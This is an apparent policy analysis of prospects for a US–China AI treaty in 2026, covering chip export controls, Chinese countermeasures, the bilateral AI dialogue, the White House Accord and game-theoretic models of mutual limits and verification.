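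### What this means for a treaty between the two powers

China's insistence on the UN almost certainly does not rule out an AI treaty with the United States. China founded WAICO and agreed with Trump on an incident channel, so it does not require every AI agreement to go through the UN. The two countries also have binding treaties on other subjects that they negotiated directly, such as their 1980 consular convention. But China's AI agreements outside the UN either concern cooperation or create no legal obligation, so Beijing could still argue that limits on AI are different and should be negotiated at the UN.

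The position that a US–China treaty on the two countries' own laboratories must go through the United Nations would be hard to defend. Under international law, a treaty does not bind countries that have not consented to it, so this one would impose no obligations on Brazil or Kenya. Developing countries might even welcome it, because it would slow only the two leading countries. There would be a much stronger case for applying China's condition if the two governments presented their treaty as rules for the whole world, or made other countries' access to technology depend on accepting it.

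A treaty can also affect countries that never signed it. Suppose China and the United States agreed to delay the release of powerful open-weight models. Developers in Kenya who rely on free Chinese models would have to wait longer for new ones, though their government had no part in the decision. China has promised such countries access to AI, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has said he does not want a "G2" of the two powers. In this case Beijing would probably seek some UN involvement, both to share the blame and because the excluded countries would have a fair complaint.

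China might ask for a process like the one that produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it once denounced. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the main terms, other governments negotiated changes in Geneva, and the General Assembly then commended the treaty and opened the way for others to join. An AI agreement could follow the same order, with the UN approving it but not controlling any laboratory. The American objection to centralized governance would then not apply, although an administration that voted against a panel of scientists might still object.

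## Equal development rights, chip export controls and limits on AI

To agree on limits on AI, China and the United States would have to settle how much each country may build, and they would start from unequal positions. China's claim to equal development rights matters a great deal for a limit on computing power, because it rules out the limits that Washington would find easiest to accept, though it hardly affects a rule on reporting accidents. American chip export controls add a practical difficulty, since China could make little use of an equal right to computing power if it could not get the chips.

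### Three ways to limit computing power

Suppose one country, the leader, has 100 units of computing power for AI and another, the follower, has 20. These figures are invented. The table shows what three possible limits would allow.

| Limit | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Halving | 50 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Common ceiling of 40 | 40 | Up to 40 | None, once the follower reaches 40 |

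A freeze and a halving treat both countries alike in one sense, since each keeps the same proportion of its computing power. But either limit would entitle the leader to five times as much as the follower, only because the leader had built more before the agreement. The 2023 Initiative demands "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", and a freeze or a halving would offer at most equal rules. The common ceiling satisfies the principle because the same limit applies to every country. Under it, the leader would have to give up 60 percent of its computing power, while the follower could double its own.

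The leader would object because its companies would have to switch off chips they had bought, while the follower's companies would give up nothing. It would also lose its protection against cheating. Under a freeze, a follower that cheated would need 80 hidden units to draw level, but under the ceiling, once it had reached 40, a single hidden unit would put it ahead. The leader would therefore want much stricter inspections before it accepted a ceiling, and verification methods are not yet good enough to provide them.

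The ceiling does more than help the follower, though. If the main danger comes from the largest AI system that anyone can build, the ceiling is the strictest of the three limits, because no country could have more than 40 units, compared with 50 after a halving. But it would also leave two countries tied for the lead, each afraid of falling behind.

Naval powers had the same argument a century ago. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could have three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain had. In 1934 Japan proposed replacing the ratio with a "common upper limit". The United States and Britain refused, and Japan left the treaty system. The case suggests that a country that is behind may sign an unequal limit but is less likely to keep to the limit as the country grows stronger.

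Some limits would avoid the dispute over shares. China and the United States could require every model above a certain level of ability to pass the same tests, however many chips each country had. This would be much easier to reconcile with equal development rights. Even Gao Wen, who calls development "paramount", makes an exception for systems that could change their own objectives. Beijing would find it harder to accept a shared limit on the pace of AI development. If both countries could add 10 percent a year, the leader would go from 100 to 110 and the follower from 20 to 22, so the gap would widen from 80 to 88.

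### How American chip controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls, which require exporters to get a licence before sending China chips above set performance levels or the most advanced chipmaking machines. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology, including many chips that never enter the United States. The rule matters because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips.

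The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. BIS can presume denial, so that nearly every application fails, or it can judge applications case by case. Washington can therefore loosen the controls without changing the list of chips they cover.

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent the same chip in a foreign data centre. BIS closed much of this gap in the controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China.

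The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 Nvidia H200 chips, based on their published specifications. Developers use tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, so the threshold should cover any serious attempt to train one abroad. Data centres that already had such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions later.

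The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials see a high risk that companies there will pass the chips on to China. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, so an American cloud company in Malaysia could import chips without a licence while a Malaysian competitor could not. One reason for the exemption is that Washington can more easily punish an American company that breaks the rules. But all five countries belong to the Group of 77, and the exemption supports Beijing's complaint that the controls deny developing countries an equal chance.

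### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The United States introduced the chip export controls in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, and a year later the US government widened the rules to cover those too. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit within the new limits.

American policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Trump's officials also halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

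AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Trump next promised to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. The promise followed a summit with Xi in 2025 and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing H200 applications case by case, subject to security conditions.

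The January rules also require sellers to pay the US government part of their revenue and to send the chips through the United States for testing, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne describes the payment as a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. The two descriptions are compatible, and the route may be meant to let the government charge the payment as an import tariff, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

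By May 2026 the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up such approvals. But in July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026) reports that by late August Nvidia had shipped some H200s but still forecast no data-centre revenue from China.

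Sales then rose briefly. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

At the beginning of December 2026, American law allowed some H200 sales to China, but Nvidia was not selling any and had no plans to. Broader restrictions on more advanced chips remained. The remote-access rule was in force, and BIS was taking public comments on it until 19 January 2027.

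BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the remote-access rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also represents the United States in the AI dialogue with China. Washington evidently either thought it could tighten controls and still hold talks, or considered the controls more important.

### Chinese countermeasures

Beijing's most effective countermeasures have involved minerals. In December 2024, a day after Washington extended its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic devices. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China agreed to suspend the rare-earth controls for a year,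 and Washington suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Beijing won this relief from an American export control by offering access to minerals, without accepting limits on AI.

China has also restricted imports of chips that Washington allows it to buy. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that in August China was letting in H200s case by case, and that most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Reuters reported in November that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

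The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times what Nvidia reported selling to China in its best recent quarter. Some may have come through other sellers, or Nvidia may not have counted the sales yet. Still, American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips reached Hong Kong legally, Beijing rather than Washington was keeping them from the mainland.

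In May, Trump blamed China for the lack of sales, saying that it had not approved purchases "because they chose not to". Fudan University replied that this ignored the American conditions. Sending chips through the United States for testing had raised Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors, and accepting the revenue share could look like accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. These are understandable reasons to refuse, and they show that Beijing objects to the terms of American chip sales as well as to the bans.

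China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that it would take further countermeasures over the remote-access rule if the United States insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). It did not name any measures. The warning came days before another meeting between Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so it may have been partly preparation for those talks.

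### The official reply to the slowdown proposal

The Chinese government replied briefly to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which combined a slowdown with continued chip controls. Two days after the essay, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would "only disrupt the process of global AI governance", and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI. In the remarks reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo did not mention chips, say what China would want in return for a slowdown, or rule one out.

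It is less clear whether the commerce ministry was responding to the essay. Stan reported that the ministry had criticised it directly, but The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) mentions the ministry only as rejecting American accusations that Chinese companies had copied American models. The ministry may therefore have been replying to the US government and not to Amodei, so Guo's remarks are a more reliable guide to the official position.

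Global Times went much further than Guo. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said the true aim was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", with technological barriers among the means, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so it at least accepts that the risk exists.

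A separate article in the newspaper, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026), quoted Amodei's prediction that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, told the paper it was contradictory to seek China's cooperation while working to slow it down. He was right about the purpose of the controls, which Amodei had stated openly. But neither his comments nor the editorial is an official government position, and the ministry, which had seen the same essay, chose not to focus on chips.

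Beijing rejected Amodei's essay but did not dismiss the dangers it described. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, according to Associated Press' *China rejects Anthropic CEO’s call to curb its AI development* (2026). The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that China published a third edition of its AI safety framework within days of Guo's remarks. The new edition covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using frontier models and AI that improves itself. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

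### Coercion, time and leverage

Chinese officials argue that the controls contradict equal cooperation. On 17 November Guo called the remote-access rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in September that, in the Chinese view, Washington asks for collaboration while limiting the computing power that would make it possible. An agreement to limit AI would also require China to trust that the United States did not mean to make its lead permanent, and the controls are evidence that it might.

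Trade restrictions and binding agreements can exist together. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the Soviet Union still signed nuclear arms control treaties with the United States. But one difference between the two cases supports China's position. The Soviet Union built its missiles without American parts, so Western export controls did not determine how many it could have, whereas American chip controls restrict the same computing power that an agreement to limit it would divide among countries.

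Defenders of the export controls say they provide time and leverage. Amodei argues that a longer American lead leaves more room for safety work. That could be worthwhile even if China never signed an agreement. But the extra time may not be used for safety work, since the controls don't make American companies slow down, and Trump has said he wants to win.

The argument about leverage is that China will offer more when it is behind. Before the May 2026 summit, Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that China was interested in guardrails because of that lead. Fudan University called this view "leadership enables dialogue". But a lead alone does not make the controls a bargaining chip, because Washington would also have to be willing to lift some of them in return for limits on AI. Anyone who wants the controls in order to gain time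 has good reason not to lift them.

The United States loosened an export control that Beijing had complained about when it allowed sales of the H200 chip to China. The published terms included security conditions and a 25 percent charge, but no Chinese commitment on AI safety. Trump may have received something in return elsewhere in the trade relationship, but he wasted the concession as leverage for an AI agreement.

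### Do the controls make China likelier to sign?

In theory, chip controls make China more likely to sign an agreement only if its leaders expect the controls to keep working without one. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the follower has 20, and that without an agreement the leader would have 300 in three years. If chip controls held the follower to 30, the leader would then have ten times as much computing power, up from five times today. Even a freeze at today's levels would be better for the follower than that. But if the follower's own factories could take it to 150, the leader would have only twice as much, and a freeze would be a bad deal for the follower.

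Beijing seems to expect to do without American chips eventually. Chinese accelerators, the chips that run AI models, made up more than 41 percent of shipments in the domestic market in 2025, according to Fudan University. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, has made its V4 model work with several domestic chips, including Huawei's. Beijing's refusal of large numbers of H200s while Chinese companies are short of computing power makes little sense unless it puts the growth of its own chip industry first. If that industry develops as Beijing expects, the leverage that export controls give the United States will shrink every year.

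Some evidence, however, suggests that China still values access to foreign chips. Chinese companies have been renting computing power abroad, which suggests that domestic chips do not yet meet their needs. Beijing also protested more strongly about the November remote-access rule than its treatment of the H200 would suggest. If most of the H200s had to stay outside the mainland, access to foreign data centres was an important part of Beijing's plan, and the rule threatens that access. Lifting it might therefore be worth more to China than further H200 licences. But Beijing can protest without giving anything up, so the strength of its protest is only a rough guide to what it would concede in return.

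The controls also seem to deepen distrust of American safety proposals. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, and some analysts already regard export controls as a slowdown that Washington has forced on China alone. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who also distrusts American AI companies. Liu worries that AI will soon do his job better than he can, and he keeps working partly because other companies would go ahead without him. Both concerns could be reasons to support a mutual slowdown, but he wrote that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply. He is one researcher, and his complaint was more about the companies' control of AI than about chips.

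China's actions are consistent with chip controls having little effect on talks or political commitments. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024 and opened AI talks in September 2026, all while the controls were in place. China also did not offer to limit Chinese models in response to the loosening of controls in January 2026. But that change was small and came with terms that Beijing disliked, so it is a poor test of what a larger concession would achieve.

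There is less evidence on binding limits, because Washington has not offered China a treaty. The export controls probably make China less likely to accept a freeze or any other limit on computing power, since it would then be legally bound to a disadvantage it blames partly on the United States. The controls should matter much less for common safety tests or a ban on particular dangerous uses. If the United States offered to lift some of the controls in exchange for limits on AI, China could become more likely to sign, but that would be an effect of lifting the controls rather than keeping them.

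### Criticism or a precondition for signing?

No Chinese official appears to have said publicly that the United States must lift its chip controls before China will sign an AI agreement. Officials criticise the controls often, but their statements during 2026 stop short of that:

- In April, Guo urged the United States to "stop technological coercion" while answering a question about the alleged copying of American models, according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).
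- In June, spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers and called for dialogue, as Zhao (2026), in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation*, reported.
- In September, Guo answered the slowdown proposal without mentioning chips.
- In November, the foreign ministry promised "necessary measures" over the remote-access rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures while asking Washington to return to consultation.

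The commerce ministry said in its November statement that China would retaliate if Washington persisted. Chinese officials clearly know how to attach consequences to American conduct, but they did not threaten to refuse to sign an AI agreement or to end the AI talks.

Research institutes link chips and AI cooperation more closely. Fudan University called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. It thought China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales as a substitute for fair market access. Even so, it expected gradual, technical negotiations over chips alongside the dialogue and did not say the dialogue should wait for them.

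Beijing has good reasons not to announce that it will join an agreement only if Washington lifts the chip export controls. If it did and Washington refused, China would have to back down in public or stay out of an agreement it might want. If Washington lifted the controls, China would be under pressure to sign whatever agreement was on offer. Criticizing the controls does not commit China to anything. Officials may also have made the demand in private, where they could withdraw it without embarrassment.

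China's demand for relief from chip export controls would be hardest to avoid in negotiations over a common ceiling on computing power. A country with 20 units of computing power gains nothing from a right to 40 if it cannot buy or make the chips to get there, so China could reasonably ask the United States to lift enough controls to let it reach the ceiling. It would have much less reason to ask for this in return for accepting a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, which it could obey with the chips it already has.

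## Who must accept the rules first: the 2026 talks and the two sides' demands compared

A ban on AI-assisted biological weapons would not require a change in chip policy, but each government would still have to trust the other to keep it. During 2026, people on both sides wanted the other country to show good faith first. The two governments held talks anyway, and by early December they had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and, by the American account, on a principle about military AI, neither of which imposes requirements on companies.

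### From the Beijing summit to the White House

Trump left Beijing on 15 May 2026 with an agreement to hold talks on AI but little idea of what they would cover. China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue on 19 May, before the White House formally did, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Next Web reported that the summit had produced no schedule, working group or signed text. Neither government had said on the record what the "standard guardrails" they discussed would include.

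The previous US-China AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement or project. American officials complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials complained about chip controls. Diplomats and security officials ran that meeting, but in 2026 the work went to Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also negotiate on trade. They can offer each other more than the diplomats could, but they may also neglect AI safety while bargaining over tariffs and soybeans.

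On 30 August Yuyuantantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, published its terms for "substantive" talks. Three weeks later, Chinese and American economic officials discussed a communication channel for AI concerns (Euronews, *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns*, 2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The most concrete result of the September talks therefore seems to have begun as an American proposal that would apply equally to both governments.

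On 24 September, the day of his White House talks with Xi, Trump posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). In Xinhua's Chinese account of the talks, Xi said the two countries should play to their strengths and not guard against each other. He supported further AI dialogue and joint work against misuse, and attached no conditions to either. Roytburg listed looser chip controls among Xi's main requests that week, but in Xinhua's account Xi did not link them to the dialogue.

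Each government then published its own version of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ on the timing of the next exchange. The White House said "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026".

### Did the November round take place?

By early December, neither government appears to have announced that a formal November round had taken place. Talks in October would have satisfied the American wording. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that there had been conversations "at a technical level", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). He called them a work in progress and had nothing to announce. A week later, EconoTimes still described the November talks as due.

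Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, which may have taken the place of a separate round of talks. Officials had been discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the meeting since October, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Afterwards Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

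Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. If a commander ordered an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, the attack would be allowed under a rule against autonomous major actions, because a human launched it, but not under a rule that a human must take part in every decision. Either rule would go further than Xi's 2024 affirmation with President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons.

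The Chinese version is vaguer. According to Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi said the two countries should improve coordination, guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The readout does not mention military AI or another round of dialogue. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader deal, but neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's reported remarks support that account. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

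The apparent lack of a November round is weak evidence that China was holding out for its conditions. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and asked for more coordination on AI, even though the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect that day. They plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A line between threats and competition

Yuyuantantian set two terms in its post. According to Bloomberg, it demanded a clear distinction between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition", which "must be drawn jointly by all participating parties". It also wanted the United States to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

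The demand for a jointly drawn line has a reasonable basis, because American companies would profit from stopping some of the things Washington calls security threats. The dispute over copying American models through distillation is the clearest example. If one government decides what counts as a threat, it can present a commercial grievance as a safety rule. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, made a friendlier version of the argument in an interview published on 30 September, saying that the two countries needed to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" (ChinaTechNews, *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI*, 2026).

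Deciding jointly what counts as a threat would also give each side a veto. Read broadly, this condition would require Beijing's agreement before Washington could treat a Chinese hacking model as a threat. No American government would accept that, nor would Beijing accept the equivalent. Beijing did not seek Washington's agreement before a Chinese government database reported a "backdoor" in Anthropic's Claude.

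A narrower version would be much easier to accept. The two governments would decide jointly which dangers their agreement covers, and each would keep its own policy on everything else. Treaties routinely do this when they define their terms.

Bessent said the understanding the two governments had already reached on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". But he also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, so cyber risks remain in dispute.

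Unofficial experts have been working on a way to sort AI risks into tiers. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a November 2025 meeting in Dubai on this topic, where participants discussed specific scenarios and what each side means by "loss of control". If the two governments agreed on the tiers, they could put only the top one under joint rules and keep competing in the rest.

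The double meaning of 安全 (safety or security) could also mislead English readers here. If Bloomberg's "security threats" translates a phrase containing that word, the phrase in the post may cover laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

### Does the White House Accord provide the proof?

The "same" rules in the post may be the rules that Chinese companies already face or the rules that Washington would want an agreement to impose on them. On either reading, the United States would have to point to rules that already bind American companies.

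In May, the United States had few binding federal rules on AI to cite. Bessent praised the leading companies' work with the government and said, "Everything has been voluntary by the companies."

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with Trump on 29 September, changed this somewhat. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

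These steps address two parts of the demand, safety and audits. The auditors may have to start up to a month before the standards exist. Disclosure could be a bigger problem, because an auditor's report will prove nothing to Beijing if only the companies and the White House read it.

The Accord does not meet the term as written, because its audits are voluntary and not required by any rule. A company could dismiss its auditor or leave the Accord without breaking the law. The Accord also covers only six companies, so a new developer would not have committed to anything.

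Although the Accord is voluntary, companies that depend on Washington for contracts and export licences would hesitate to break a promise to the president. A voluntary scheme can also become the basis for a law. China could reasonably accept the Accord as progress if it wanted to continue the talks, or cite its voluntary status as a reason to stop them.

California has come closer to what the post demanded. In September 2025 the state passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. But it is a state law, and three months later Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so Beijing has little reason to treat it as a lasting American commitment.

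The dates also show that the demand for proof did little to restrain Beijing. Trump and the companies signed the Accord after the first AI dialogue and four days after Xi's state visit ended, so the Accord cannot explain why China took part in either, unless American officials had privately promised it beforehand.

### Would China's own rules pass?

China can fairly say that it already regulates its AI companies by law. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 2023. Companies whose publicly available services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the cyberspace regulator. Officials can also inspect a provider and make it explain its training data and algorithms. Since September 2025, further rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

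The best argument for the post's demand is probably that it would have the United States catch up with China rather than go first. American companies have volunteered for checks, while Chinese companies that refuse them can lose the right to operate.

However, the Interim Measures cover different dangers from the ones the two governments would need to discuss. They deal largely with content and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They do not require tests of whether a model can escape its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

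The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model capable of dangerous hacking and run it internally without being subject to the Measures. People who fear AI systems that build their successors are worried about this kind of internal use.

China has other instruments that address these dangers more directly, but they have mostly been voluntary. The first two editions of its AI safety framework were guidance without penalties. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, promised through an industry association to set up safety teams and test their models, among other safety commitments. Those promises are quite similar to those in the White House Accord, which the companies' American rivals signed almost two years later.

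An American who demanded proof from China would therefore run into the same difficulty as Yuyuantantian. China's binding rules mostly cover risks other than those from frontier models, which are addressed mainly through non-binding promises. The cyberspace regulator publishes lists of the services it has registered but not its assessments of them, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it was. Neither country could prove today that its companies face adequate rules for frontier models. Common rules would be a sensible aim for the talks, but requiring them first would prevent the talks from starting.

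### How far the demands match

Officials on both sides now describe the relationship in similar words. After Xi's visit, the White House published a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Xi called for ties based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (尊重、公平、对等). In September he had used a different formula for trade, "equality, respect and mutual benefit" (平等、尊重、互惠). His November word for reciprocity, 对等, is also the usual Chinese translation of "reciprocal" in Trump's "reciprocal tariffs".

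The two leaders may agree on the word but mean different things by it, and neither has said what it would require on AI. Xi applied the formula to the whole relationship and specifically to work on drugs, deportations and telecom fraud, but he did not repeat it in his next sentence, which was about AI.

The table compares the demands themselves. It includes demands from state media and company executives as well as from the two governments.

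| Issue | Chinese demands | American demands | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | Washington proves its companies face rules before "substantive" talks (Yuyuantantian) | China joins before any slowdown uses up the American lead (Amodei) | Mirrored | Each wants the other bound before it takes the larger risk |
| Who defines a threat | The participants, jointly (Yuyuantantian) | Washington decides for itself, as with chips and distillation | One-sided | Only the Chinese side asks for a shared definition |
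| Whose firms are covered | American firms, under the same rules | Chinese firms, under the same limits (Amodei) | Mirrored | Each worries that only its own firms will obey |
| Access to technology | Looser chip controls | Steady supplies of rare earths, an end to distillation, and chip controls kept | Partly mirrored | Each wants something the other restricts, but they want opposite things on chips |
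| Forum | The UN as main channel | No control by international bodies | One-sided | Washington does not ask for a rival global forum |
| Verification | Proof that rules bind American firms | Checks that would reveal Chinese cheating | Partly mirrored | Both want evidence about the other, but only Americans have asked for checks on a treaty |

In both mirrored rows, the Chinese demand comes from a social media account and the American one from the head of a company. The governments have asked less of each other. Under their incident channel, neither has to go first, and both would face the same expectation.

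The demands in the one-sided rows will not necessarily cause the most trouble. The dispute over the forum matters little while both governments are willing to meet bilaterally. Access to technology is harder to settle, and other countries support Beijing on it. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reported. Chips and export controls were still in dispute after Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

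The two demands in the verification row are less alike than they seem. A Chinese official could check whether the United States has an audit law by reading it. To find out whether a Chinese laboratory is secretly breaking a limit, American inspectors would need access to its chips, records or models. The American demand is therefore much more intrusive, though the two would be equally intrusive if American laboratories also had to admit inspectors.

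### Why neither side wants to go first

A simple example shows why two governments might both want an agreement and still not reach one. Each can bind itself to a limit on AI or remain unbound. The invented numbers show how good each outcome is for each country, with the American number first.

| | China binds itself | China stays free |
|---|---|---|
| **United States binds itself** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
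| **United States stays free** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both countries bind themselves, each gets 3, because both are safer. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one does, it gets 0, because it slows down while its rival does not. The rival gets T, and the problem depends on how large T is.

Suppose T is 2. Each country then prefers to bind itself if the other does, since 3 is more than 2, and to stay free if the other stays free, since 1 is more than 0. So neither wants to cheat, but each may stay free because it fears the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance problem.

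Suppose China binds itself with probability *p*. In this version, the United States gets 3*p* on average if it binds itself and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, if it stays free. Binding itself is therefore the better choice when *p* is more than one half. The same is true for China, so each side only has to persuade the other that it is more likely than not to keep its word.

Now suppose T is 4, because a country that races ahead alone gains a large advantage. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which staying free is better whatever the other country does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Staying free brings 1 + 3*p* on average, which is always one point more than binding. Trust doesn't solve this, because even a country certain of its rival's good faith would gain by cheating.

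An agreement would then need verification and penalties. Suppose a country that cheats has a chance *q* of being caught and loses *F* points if it is. Cheating on a partner that complies then earns an average of 4 − *qF* points, so complying is better only if *q* times *F* is more than 1. Inspectors would have to catch more than half of all violations if the penalty were 2 points, and more than a fifth if it were 5.

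No court could reliably impose such a penalty on China or the United States, so each would have to impose it on the other. Either country could leave the agreement and resume development, or restrict the other's access to chips or rare earths.

Much of the public disagreement between the two governments can be seen as a disagreement about the size of T. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, which implies that T is very large. His remark in May that guardrails are hard to propose between competitors follows from that view. Xie said that the relationship should be a race to catch up with each other, not a wrestling match that one side wins. If he is right, T is small. But China's government also wants to lead in AI, and Xie, as an ambassador, has good reason to make cooperation sound easy.

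What each side needs before it accepts a rule probably differs by subject. Neither government gains much by letting terrorists use its models to make a biological weapon, so assurance may be enough there. A government could gain a lot by breaking a limit on the pace of AI development, especially if AI can speed up its own improvement, so assurance may not be enough in that case. The rule on military AI may also be one of the harder cases, because a country whose weapons never wait for a human could react faster in battle, and outsiders could hardly tell from a weapon's exterior whether its software waits for one.

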